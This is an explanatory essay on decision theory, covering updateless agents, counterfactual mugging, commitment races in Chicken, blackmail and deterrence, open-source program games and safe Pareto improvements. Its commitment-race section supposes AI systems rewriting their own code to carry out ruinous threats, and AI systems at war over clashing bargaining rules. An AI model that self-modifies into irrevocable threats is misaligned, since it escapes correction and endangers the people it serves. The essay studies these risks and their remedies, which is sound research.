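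The digit is 0, and Omega asks for the money. Unlike a coin toss, the digit could not have come out differently, so the agent would be paying for the sake of a world that contains a contradiction. People who pay in the original coin game can justify paying here too. To someone who has not done the calculation, the digit is as uncertain as a coin toss, and the agent would have signed the same contract for either.

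That justification is hard to extend to all of mathematics. Few people would pay if the request depended on the first digit of pi after the decimal point, which they have known since school. An agent who judged policies as if she knew no mathematics could not work out what any policy was worth, because that takes arithmetic. She has to take some mathematical facts for granted, and nobody has found a principled way to choose which.

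One proposal, from the discussion of Soto's post *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, is to judge policies using everything one learns by calculation but nothing one learns by observation. An agent who does this pays when a coin toss settles the game but refuses when a digit of pi does. She never has a reason to avoid thinking clearly, and the proposal's proponent considers that worth the occasional loss. If she expects many games based on digits, she can bind herself before she calculates them, for example by building another agent to play for her. So she still sometimes needs to bind herself, much as an evidential decision theorist does before looking into transparent boxes.

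Soto, following the philosopher W. V. Quine, answers that there is no sharp line between observing and calculating. Someone who reads a digit of pi off a calculator's screen has arguably done both. Soto also objects, more practically, that other agents may not respect the same line and may take advantage of those who do.

### Early beliefs that turn out to be foolish

Demski tests the updateless view by having Omega return a week after the agent pays and ask for another $100 on the basis of the same toss. Omega will do this every week forever. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given her $10,000 for every week in which she would have paid after tails. Each payment is as good a bet as the first by her beliefs before the toss, so an updateless agent never stops paying. After a hundred weeks, she has spent $10,000 because of a toss whose result she has known for almost two years.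 Demski expects many readers who would have paid the first time to feel like fools by then, and to feel worse if Omega is using a digit of pi instead of a coin.

Her early beliefs were reasonable in this example, but they might not have been. Suppose she had thought it equally likely that she lived on Earth, where Omega plays its game once, or in a world ruled by lizards who reward people for having a policy of updating. Demski gives no figures, but say the lizards pay $6,000. By those beliefs, a policy of paying Omega is worth 0.5 × $4,950 = $2,475, and a policy of refusing is worth 0.5 × $6,000 = $3,000. She therefore refuses Omega, even if she has spent her whole life on Earth and long ago stopped expecting to meet the lizards.

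This casts doubt on the claim that updateless agents pay in counterfactual mugging. They pay only if nothing else in their early beliefs outweighs the $4,950 expected gain. An agent who is going to learn about the world has to start with a broad range of hypotheses, some of them bizarre, and under any of these she might be rewarded or punished for what she does on Earth. She can't dismiss such a hypothesis when she finds evidence against it, because she judges policies by its initial probability.

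Yudkowsky, commenting on Soto's post, denies that updateless agents refuse to learn. He says that learning is reacting to new information in the way one's past self would have wanted, and that an agent who does this never has to avoid information. Soto agrees that such an agent can learn, but he worries that her prior, the beliefs she started with, determines which of her later acts may depend on which discoveries. If the prior is bad, it may rule out the responses she needs, and he thinks there is no rule independent of her beliefs for deciding in advance when to allow them.

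Demski considers a compromise called *Eventual Learning*. The agent judges policies by beliefs that include her older evidence but not her most recent, and all evidence eventually becomes old enough to count. If that takes a year, she pays Omega 52 times, a total of $5,200, before she accepts that the coin landed tails. If Omega turns up with a new coin, she pays again. Lizards stop influencing her once they have failed to appear for long enough.

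The compromise has an obvious drawback. Before the toss, she would have valued every payment after the first year at $4,950 too, so she would have wanted to bind herself to keep paying. Demski grants this and doesn't claim that Eventual Learning is a requirement of rationality. He answers that a reason supplied by the prior is good only if the prior is good. He imagines designers who want an AI system to act on human beliefs and have narrowed these down to two candidates, one of which would lead to disaster. They would want the system to find out which candidate was correct and use that one, rather than keep compromising between the two because both had once seemed possible.

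### Commitments that an agent can reopen

Eventual Learning deals with evidence about possibilities the agent considered from the start, but she may never have thought of a reversed predictor. Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023), in *Open-minded updatelessness*, distinguish two ways for an updateless agent to respond when she thinks of a new possibility. A *closed-minded* agent ignores it and keeps to her plan, while an *open-minded* agent asks what probability she should have given it at the outset and follows the policy that would then have been best. They worry that AI systems competing to commit first might fix their policies before thinking of something important.

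Their main example is a game of Chicken. Alice and a predictor drive towards each other, and each can swerve or drive on. The predictor forecasts Alice's policy and moves first. She scores 0 if only the predictor swerves, −1 if only she does, and −10 if they crash. A normal predictor swerves if it expects her to drive on regardless, so she commits to driving on. She has not thought of a "crazy" predictor, which drives on whatever her policy is.

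The predictor drives on, and only then it occurs to her that the predictor may be crazy. If she is closed-minded, she drives on and crashes. If she is open-minded, she considers the probability c that she should have given to crazy predictors from the start. A policy of always driving on would have been worth −10c, and a policy of swerving when the predictor doesn't would have been worth −1, so she swerves if c is more than 1 in 10. If she settles on 1 in 50, she drives on and crashes too.

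The agent is updateless because she doesn't treat the predictor's behaviour as evidence. If she did, she would conclude that a predictor who drives on against someone with her policy must be crazy, and she would always swerve. A normal predictor could foresee that and would drive on every time.

An agent who committed to one-boxing before she had thought of reversed predictors can reconsider in the same way. She works out what s should have been and keeps the commitment if the answer is below 0.4995. But she can do this only if the commitment is part of her own decision rule. A contract that someone else enforces still binds her after she thinks of something new, and Macé and colleagues let her choose only among policies that fit what she has already done.

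Even with a revisable commitment, she needs a way to find s. *Reverse Bayesianism*, a popular principle, holds that thinking of a new possibility should leave the ratios between one's old probabilities unchanged. Someone who thought rain twice as likely as snow, and then thinks of hail, should still think rain twice as likely as snow. But the principle doesn't limit the probability of hail, or of a reversed predictor. Macé and colleagues also report objections to the principle, since thinking of a new possibility can be relevant to how likely the old ones are relative to each other. They want agents to have general principles for assigning initial probabilities, which the agents could improve, but they don't supply any.

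Open-mindedness also makes an agent exploitable. If a normal predictor knows that Alice will swerve once she has thought of crazy predictors, it can drive on to make her think of them. She then scores −1 against a predictor that would have swerved for a closed-minded driver. Macé and colleagues prove that no general rule can both always choose the best policy by the revised initial beliefs and be safe from this kind of exploitation, and they prefer choosing the best policy. If c is 1 in 5, open-mindedness lowers Alice's score by one point against each of the four normal predictors and raises it by nine against the crazy one, an average gain of one point per game.

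Soto thinks this does not change the basic trade-off. An agent can let her acts depend on what she discovers, which makes her easier to manipulate, or she can refuse, which leaves her stuck with her mistakes. On his view, an agent who chooses to be open-minded is choosing a compromise between these risks based on her current beliefs. A defender replied that if the agent knows of a specific danger in staying open-minded, stopping can be the right choice under the theory itself, and if she knows of none, it would be arbitrary to assume that one exists. The reply is reasonable for those two cases, but it does not cover an agent who has good reason to expect surprises without knowing what they will be.

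### Hypotheses that bargain

Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025) makes a more definite proposal, where UDT stands for updateless decision theory. The agent divides her prior into hypotheses and treats them as parties to a negotiation. If they can't agree, she updates on her evidence as usual. Otherwise she chooses the policy that maximises the *product* of their gains over that fallback, which economists call the Nash bargaining solution.

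Suppose heads and tails count as separate hypotheses. In counterfactual mugging, paying gains $10,000 under heads but loses $100 under tails. Because paying leaves the tails hypothesis worse off, the bargaining rule doesn't support it, and the agent refuses. In the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, she pays, because each side gives up $100 and receives $10,000, for a net gain of $9,900. If heads and tails instead belong to a single hypothesis about a fair coin, paying in counterfactual mugging has an expected gain of $4,950 under that hypothesis, so she pays there too. Her choice in counterfactual mugging therefore depends on how she divides her prior into hypotheses, which the bargaining rule doesn't settle.

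The method is somewhat attractive as an answer to the lizards, since a hypothesis can no longer determine her policy just because the rewards it predicts are enormous. But it also allows one hypothesis to prevent gains for others. The discussion of *Geometric UDT* gives the case of two hypotheses with exactly opposed values, where any gain for one is a loss for the other. The only deals that leave neither worse off give both a gain of zero. The product of the gains is then zero for every such deal, so the rule is indifferent between no deal and one that would greatly benefit a third hypothesis without harming any other. The discussion suggests that the method could probably be improved.

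### Whether an open-minded agent would bind herself

Functional decision theorists wanted a theory whose followers never need to restrain their later selves. It is unclear whether open-minded updatelessness is such a theory. Demski wrote in 2024 that he knew of no proof that even a fully updateless agent would choose to remain as she is. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport have since sketched some basic results on when agents, including those that follow several versions of updateless decision theory, preserve their own properties over time. In a forum entry last edited in May 2026, Demski still says that open-minded updatelessness "seeks to combine" the advantages of updating and not updating.

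Macé and colleagues think an open-minded agent would want to close her mind only for one or more of three reasons: staying open takes too much computation, it might lead her to beliefs or values she now rejects, or others respond differently to a mind they know is closed. The third reason applies to Alice. Before the game, she is sure that the predictor is normal, and she would pay up to some amount to make her commitment final if this would stop the predictor from trying to change her mind. She calculates that this is worth the money because she has not yet thought of the driver who won't swerve.

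## Commitments between agents who predict one another

Most predictors in the earlier problems follow a fixed rule, such as filling a box or sending a letter according to what they foresee, so an agent who knows the rule can work out which policy works best. Other people, by contrast, have their own aims and can also bind themselves. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling argued that a negotiator can gain by giving up her freedom to back down, because the other side then has to adjust instead.

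The game of Chicken shows how this works. Ann and Ben are the drivers this time, and each can dare (drive on) or swerve. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, use these payoffs, with Ann's first:

| | Ben dares | Ben swerves |
|---|---|---|
| Ann dares | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
| Ann swerves | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

Each driver wants to dare if the other will swerve and to swerve if the other will dare. If neither can commit, one stable way to play is for each to dare at random one time in six, because neither can then gain by changing strategy alone. Each expects a payoff of about 2.67, and they crash in one game out of 36 on average.

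Now suppose Ann pulls off her steering wheel and throws it out of the window where Ben can see it. He can get 1 by swerving or −9 by daring, so he swerves and she gets 5. She benefits from giving up her option to swerve. But if Ben throws out his own wheel at the same moment, neither can swerve and they both get −9.

Suppose each driver has one chance to commit before the game and must decide without knowing what the other is doing. If Ben commits with probability c, committing is worth 5 − 14c to Ann. Waiting gets her 1 if he commits and 2.67 if he doesn't, so she should commit if c is below about 19%. In equilibrium, each driver commits about 19% of the time. Each then expects 2.35, down from 2.67 without commitment, and the chance of a crash rises from 2.8% to about 5.4%. Either driver would benefit from being the only one able to commit, but both are worse off when both can.

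### Racing to commit before thinking

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that agents who predict one another will hurry to commit. His argument concerns "consequentialists", agents who choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. Such an agent gives in to a credible threat even if someone made it just to exploit her, and makes threats herself whenever she expects the victim to give in. Kokotajlo calls these agents both cowards and bullies. When two of them meet, the one who commits first can largely control what the other does.

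Which agent commits "first" depends on what each knows about the other's commitment, not on the clock. If Ben throws out his wheel at noon and Ann throws out hers at one o'clock without having heard, Ben gains nothing by acting an hour earlier. If Ann can predict at noon that Ben will commit at one, she will give way to a commitment he hasn't made yet. An agent loses the race by learning of the other's commitment before making her own, so she can be better off knowing less.

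She also has a reason to learn more before committing, since a hasty commitment may be a bad one. But other agents may be learning about her in the meantime, and she can influence them only with commitments she has already made. Kokotajlo compares this to the centipede game, in which two players take turns deciding whether to take a growing pot of money. They would do best to let it grow, but each wants to take it just before the other does.

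Hasty commitments can clash even when both sides mean to be reasonable. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that rewrite themselves to punish bullies severely. The first counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying. The second uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have received. He gives no figures, but suppose they are dividing $10 and the first system has no use for more than $5. The Nash solution gives them $5 each, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives the first $3.33 and the second $6.67, two thirds of each one's maximum. The first therefore demands $5 and the second $6.67, which adds up to $11.67. Each considers the other a bully, and they end up at war.

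One objection is that agents clever enough to rewrite themselves would foresee this. Kokotajlo replies that they have to commit before they have done much thinking, so they may not yet be clever enough to foresee it. Another objection is that people rarely carry out ruinous threats. He answers that AI systems could bind themselves by altering their code, could make their commitments credible more easily than people can, and might have less reason to worry about retaliation or their reputations. He is not certain that the problem is big. When he first heard of updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, and he is now glad that he had no way to make the resolution binding.

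*Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (2023) considers irrevocable commitments that can depend on other agents' strategies, such as self-executing contracts on a blockchain. It finds a clear advantage in moving first. The outcome of a long game may be settled while the players are making their commitments, and they can't change it afterward.

### Why prediction doesn't end the race

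An agent who foresees that the other driver will dare can avoid a crash by swerving, but the other driver can exploit her foresight. If Ann predicts Ben perfectly and always makes the best reply, Ben can commit to daring and be sure of getting 5. Ann is then in the same position as a driver who has just seen her opponent throw his steering wheel out of the window. She would do better if Ben thought she couldn't predict him.

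If Ann and Ben can predict each other, Ann's choice depends on her forecast of Ben's, which depends on his forecast of hers. Two programs that try to simulate each other in full may never finish. One of them has to stop and choose without knowing what the other will do, and whichever stops first can win by daring if the other goes on to predict its choice.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), a forum post about artificial superintelligence, originally proposed that an agent should refuse to simulate the other side until it has made its own commitment. Within days, its author reported a "potentially fatal flaw" in the argument. The post now claims only that, if both sides race and their commitments overlap slightly, its method can keep the overlap from growing into a disaster. That might help with an overlap like the $1.67 above, but not with two drivers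 in Chicken who have both committed to daring, because they have no smaller demand to fall back on.

If Ann is updateless, she won't change her policy just because she learns that Ben has committed. But she may not escape the race, because going updateless, Kokotajlo says, "is like making a bunch of commitments all at once". She still has to choose her policy by her prior, which includes beliefs about what kind of driver Ben is.

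Like Alice, who faced a predictor that might be crazy, Ann has to consider the probability c that Ben will dare whatever she does, instead of predicting her policy and making the best reply. With these payoffs, a policy of giving way to a driver who dares gets her 1 in either case, and a policy of always daring is worth 5 − 14c, so she should always dare if c is below 2/7, or about 29%. If Ann and Ben each put c at 20%, they both adopt the policy of always daring and crash, although each thought the other was 80% likely to give way.

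They crash even if they discover each other's policies in time to swerve, because each decided in advance not to respond to that discovery. The outcome of the race now depends on their priors. An agent who is not yet updateless also has a reason to become so early, before she learns anything that would make her yield. A revisable commitment would let Ann reconsider c, but Ben could exploit her willingness to reconsider.

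A functional decision theorist might object that nobody has a reason to commit to daring against an opponent who will never yield. That is true if Ben knows Ann's policy when he chooses his own. But if he committed earlier because he wrongly guessed that she would yield, they will both dare, and both will be worse off than if he had yielded.

### Blackmailers who don't look

The same difficulty limits what an agent can achieve by refusing to give in to threats. In the mechanical blackmail problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from Soares and Fallenstein, a blackmailer has a secret that incriminates both her and her victim. Her computer program will publish it unless the victim pays $1,000. Publication would cost each of them $1,000,000, and she can't stop the program once it is running.

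Because the blackmailer has so much to lose, she should start the program only if she is more than about 99.9% sure that the victim will pay. If she can predict the victim, she can choose between two policies. The table lists her result first and the victim's second.

| | Victim would pay | Victim would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Threaten only those who would pay | +$1,000, −$1,000 | $0, $0 |
| Threaten everyone | +$1,000, −$1,000 | −$1,000,000, −$1,000,000 |

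If the victim's policy is already fixed, threatening everyone never earns the blackmailer more and may cost her a million. So a victim who reliably refuses is safe from a blackmailer who predicts the refusal.

Threatening everyone makes sense only as a way to change what victims do. A functional decision theorist who is sure that the program will run whatever her policy is pays, because she would rather lose $1,000 than $1,000,000. If she isn't sure, she refuses as long as she thinks fewer than one blackmailer in 1,000 is like this. According to *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020), FDT's commitment works better the more accurately the opponent predicts. A blackmailer can therefore defeat it by not predicting, much as Ben can win at Chicken by not looking.

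A victim who would refuse to pay can deter some of these blackmailers. Suppose a blackmailer decides to threaten everyone because she expects victims to pay once they learn that she makes no exceptions. If she can foresee that they will refuse even then, she has no reason to adopt this policy. Refusal doesn't deter a blackmailer whose threats don't depend on predicting how victims will respond, perhaps because she is malicious or committed herself before thinking about them.

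A victim who is known to refuse demands but receives one anyway has good evidence that she is dealing with such a person. If she follows FDT and thought beforehand that such people were rare enough, she still refuses, just as she would if someone had sent the demand by mistake.

### The paradox of deterrence

Before he devised the toxin puzzle, Gregory Kavka looked at the problem from the threatener's side. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), he considered a country that can best prevent a nuclear attack by sincerely intending to retaliate. If the attack came anyway, retaliation would kill a great many innocent people, and by then it would prevent nothing.

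Suppose the country would lose 100 in an attack and another 1,000 by retaliating, because it cares about the people it would kill. Without a threat of retaliation, the chance of an attack is 20%, so the country expects to lose 20. With a threat, the chance falls to 1% and the expected loss is 0.01 × 1,100 = 11. The threat is worth making, but only because the country will probably never have to carry it out. If the chance of an attack despite the threat were above about 1.8%, the country would do better to make no threat. If an attack does come, retaliating adds 1,000 to the loss of 100 and achieves nothing.

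Kavka concluded that it can be right to form an intention even though it would be wrong to act on it. He also thought that a fully rational and good person might be unable to form the intention, because she can see she would have no good reason to carry it out. She might therefore have a moral reason to corrupt herself by becoming someone who would retaliate. Schelling's victim of armed robbery needed to be irrational for only a few minutes, whereas a country that relies on deterrence must stay willing to retaliate for as long as the danger lasts.

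A causal decision theorist can accept both parts of this. If potential attackers would learn of it in time, she would install a machine that retaliates automatically. But if she were attacked without such a machine, she would not retaliate. By the figures above, a functional decision theorist would retaliate even without a machine, if the lower chance of attack really depends on what she would do. David Gauthier once accepted that conclusion but later gave it up.

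The figures also assume that potential attackers respond to threats. A country that refuses on principle to give in to threats may attack anyway, just as a stubborn victim may refuse to pay a blackmailer. Each side can see itself as resisting blackmail, since the defender regards its threat as deterrence and the other country regards it as coercion. Two countries that each carry out their own threats and ignore everyone else's are in the same position as the AI systems with clashing ideas of bullying.

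### Commitments that depend on the other side's code

One remedy is to make commitments conditional. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) explains that an unconditional commitment by one player can't bring about mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. If Ann commits to cooperate, Ben does best by defecting. But if each commits to cooperate on condition that the other does, neither gains by backing out. This requires them to reveal their strategies or source code, which may be impractical.

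*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies games in which each player submits a program that can read the other's code before it acts. A *program equilibrium* is a pair of programs such that neither player would gain by submitting a different one. In the simplest example, due to Moshe Tennenholtz, both players submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and otherwise defects. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used earlier, they score 2 each, and a player who switches to any other program scores at most 1. But two versions of Tennenholtz's program that differ only in a variable name will defect against each other.

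DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", is less fragile. It searches for a proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one. A program that defects against DupocBot can't exploit it, because there is no valid proof that the program will cooperate. Andrew Critch and colleagues proved in 2022 that two DupocBots cooperate with each other if the maximum length is large enough, even though each seems to need a proof about the other's search before its own can succeed. The explanation is Löb's theorem in logic, which implies, roughly, that if a system can prove "if it is provable that both programs cooperate, then they cooperate", it can prove that they cooperate. The programs' code makes the quoted statement true, so both searches succeed.

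Duclaux and colleagues specify a formal system for such proofs and have checked their results by computer. They also consider programs that receive only partial information about each other, as a probability distribution over the programs the other player might have submitted. In their experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, more transparency made more cooperation possible in equilibrium. It also led to more cooperation in a model where successful programs become more common over time.

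The prisoner's dilemma has only one outcome that both players prefer to mutual defection. In Chicken, both drivers want to avoid a crash but disagree about who should swerve, and conditional commitments can support many different agreements. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) shows that programs which read each other's code can still fail to coordinate. Two assistants, for instance, might have to agree on a meeting time for their employers. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first employer and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants pick different slots, neither employer gets anything.

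Suppose each employer expects the other to submit a program that chooses its employer's favourite slot but yields to any program that always chooses its own employer's favourite. The best reply is a program that never yields. If both employers submit one, the programs can read each other perfectly and still choose different slots, because neither program's choice depends on what it reads.

### Making failure less costly

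DiGiovanni and colleagues propose programs that *renegotiate*. Each program has a default way of playing, and if the two defaults would lead to a wasteful outcome, the programs look for an alternative that both accept. In the meeting problem, they could move from a clash to slot 3, which gives each employer 1 instead of nothing.

This is an example of a *safe Pareto improvement*, a change to the way people play that leaves nobody worse off however they would have played without it. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, no player has a reason to refuse renegotiation up to the least she would get in any efficient outcome. An outcome is efficient if nobody can be made better off without making somebody else worse off. In Chicken, this would guarantee each driver at least 1, her payoff for swerving when the other dares. The players need not agree on what is fair or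 have accurate beliefs about each other. But they must be able to read each other's programs exactly, choose to renegotiate when otherwise indifferent, and be certain that nobody will punish them for being willing to renegotiate.

The guarantee is relative to the players' default behaviour, which may change once they expect to renegotiate. Suppose a crash in Chicken gives each driver 1 instead of −9. If Ben dares, Ann gets 1 whether she dares or swerves. If Ben swerves, she gets 5 by daring and 3 by swerving. Both drivers may then dare every time and get 1 each, although they could have expected 2.67 each without any agreement.

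Sauerberg and Oesterheld avoid this by changing all the payoffs in proportion. In their schemes, the players commit to translate each result of a *token game* into real actions. They then play the token game by writing their choices on paper and revealing them. If the token game has the same strategic structure as the original game and higher payoffs, they should play it the same way and end up better off. This assumes that players never choose an act that is worse than another whatever the other players do, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way.

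Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study commitments that a court could enforce because others can check afterwards, from the players' actions, whether they were kept. They prove that a computer can quickly decide whether a token game of this kind exists if the players may translate its results into lotteries over real outcomes. Deciding whether the players could all benefit by promising not to take certain actions is much harder, and nobody knows a fast general method for it.

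Their 2026 paper adds payments between the agents. With the payoffs at the start of this section, Ann and Ben can't get a safe improvement by paying each other. Every outcome except a crash gives them a total of 6, the highest possible, so one can gain in those outcomes only if the other loses. If Ann's payoff when she dares and Ben swerves rises from 5 to 6, an improvement becomes possible, but only Ann can benefit from it.

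They can both gain by bringing in an outsider:

1. Ann and Ben commit to swerve in reality, whatever they write on their papers, and to pay each other whatever gives them the payoffs in the table.
2. If both write "dare", swerving gives them 3 each, and each pays 12 to whoever holds a certain security. They end up with −9 each, as if they had crashed.
3. Before they play, they sell the security. If each dares one time in six, it pays 24 with probability 1/36, so it is worth 2/3.
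4. They split the price, and each expects 3 instead of 2.67.

The fine is necessary because without it both would write "dare". Ann might have refused a simple agreement to swerve because she may expect to win 5. She can accept the token game because she expects to win just as often and also receives a third of a point. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that such improvements are nearly always available if an outsider will pay for the security. The only exception is when every outcome that might arise gives the players the same total and no other outcome would give them a higher one. The players must make no other commitments before the sale, the buyer must have no influence on how they play, and the price must not change what they believe about each other. If several improvements are possible, the players still have to agree on one.

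Self-modification offers another way to make threats less harmful. An agent could adopt a *surrogate goal*, an extra aim that threateners will target in place of what she originally cared about. *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, a guide from the research organisation Center on Long-Term Risk, traces the idea to unpublished work by Caspar Oesterheld in 2016 and a blog post by Tobias Baumann in 2017. The blackmail victim might rewrite herself to care as much about a painted stone as about her secret, and to give in just as readily to threats against it. The blackmailer would then prefer to threaten the stone, since she could smash it without incriminating herself. If the victim refused, she would lose nothing she had originally valued. But the blackmailer would also risk less, so she might make threats more often.

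All these remedies require the players to reach an arrangement before they make commitments that rule it out. Ann can join a token game only while she still has her steering wheel, and the commitment race gives her a reason to throw it away as early as she can.
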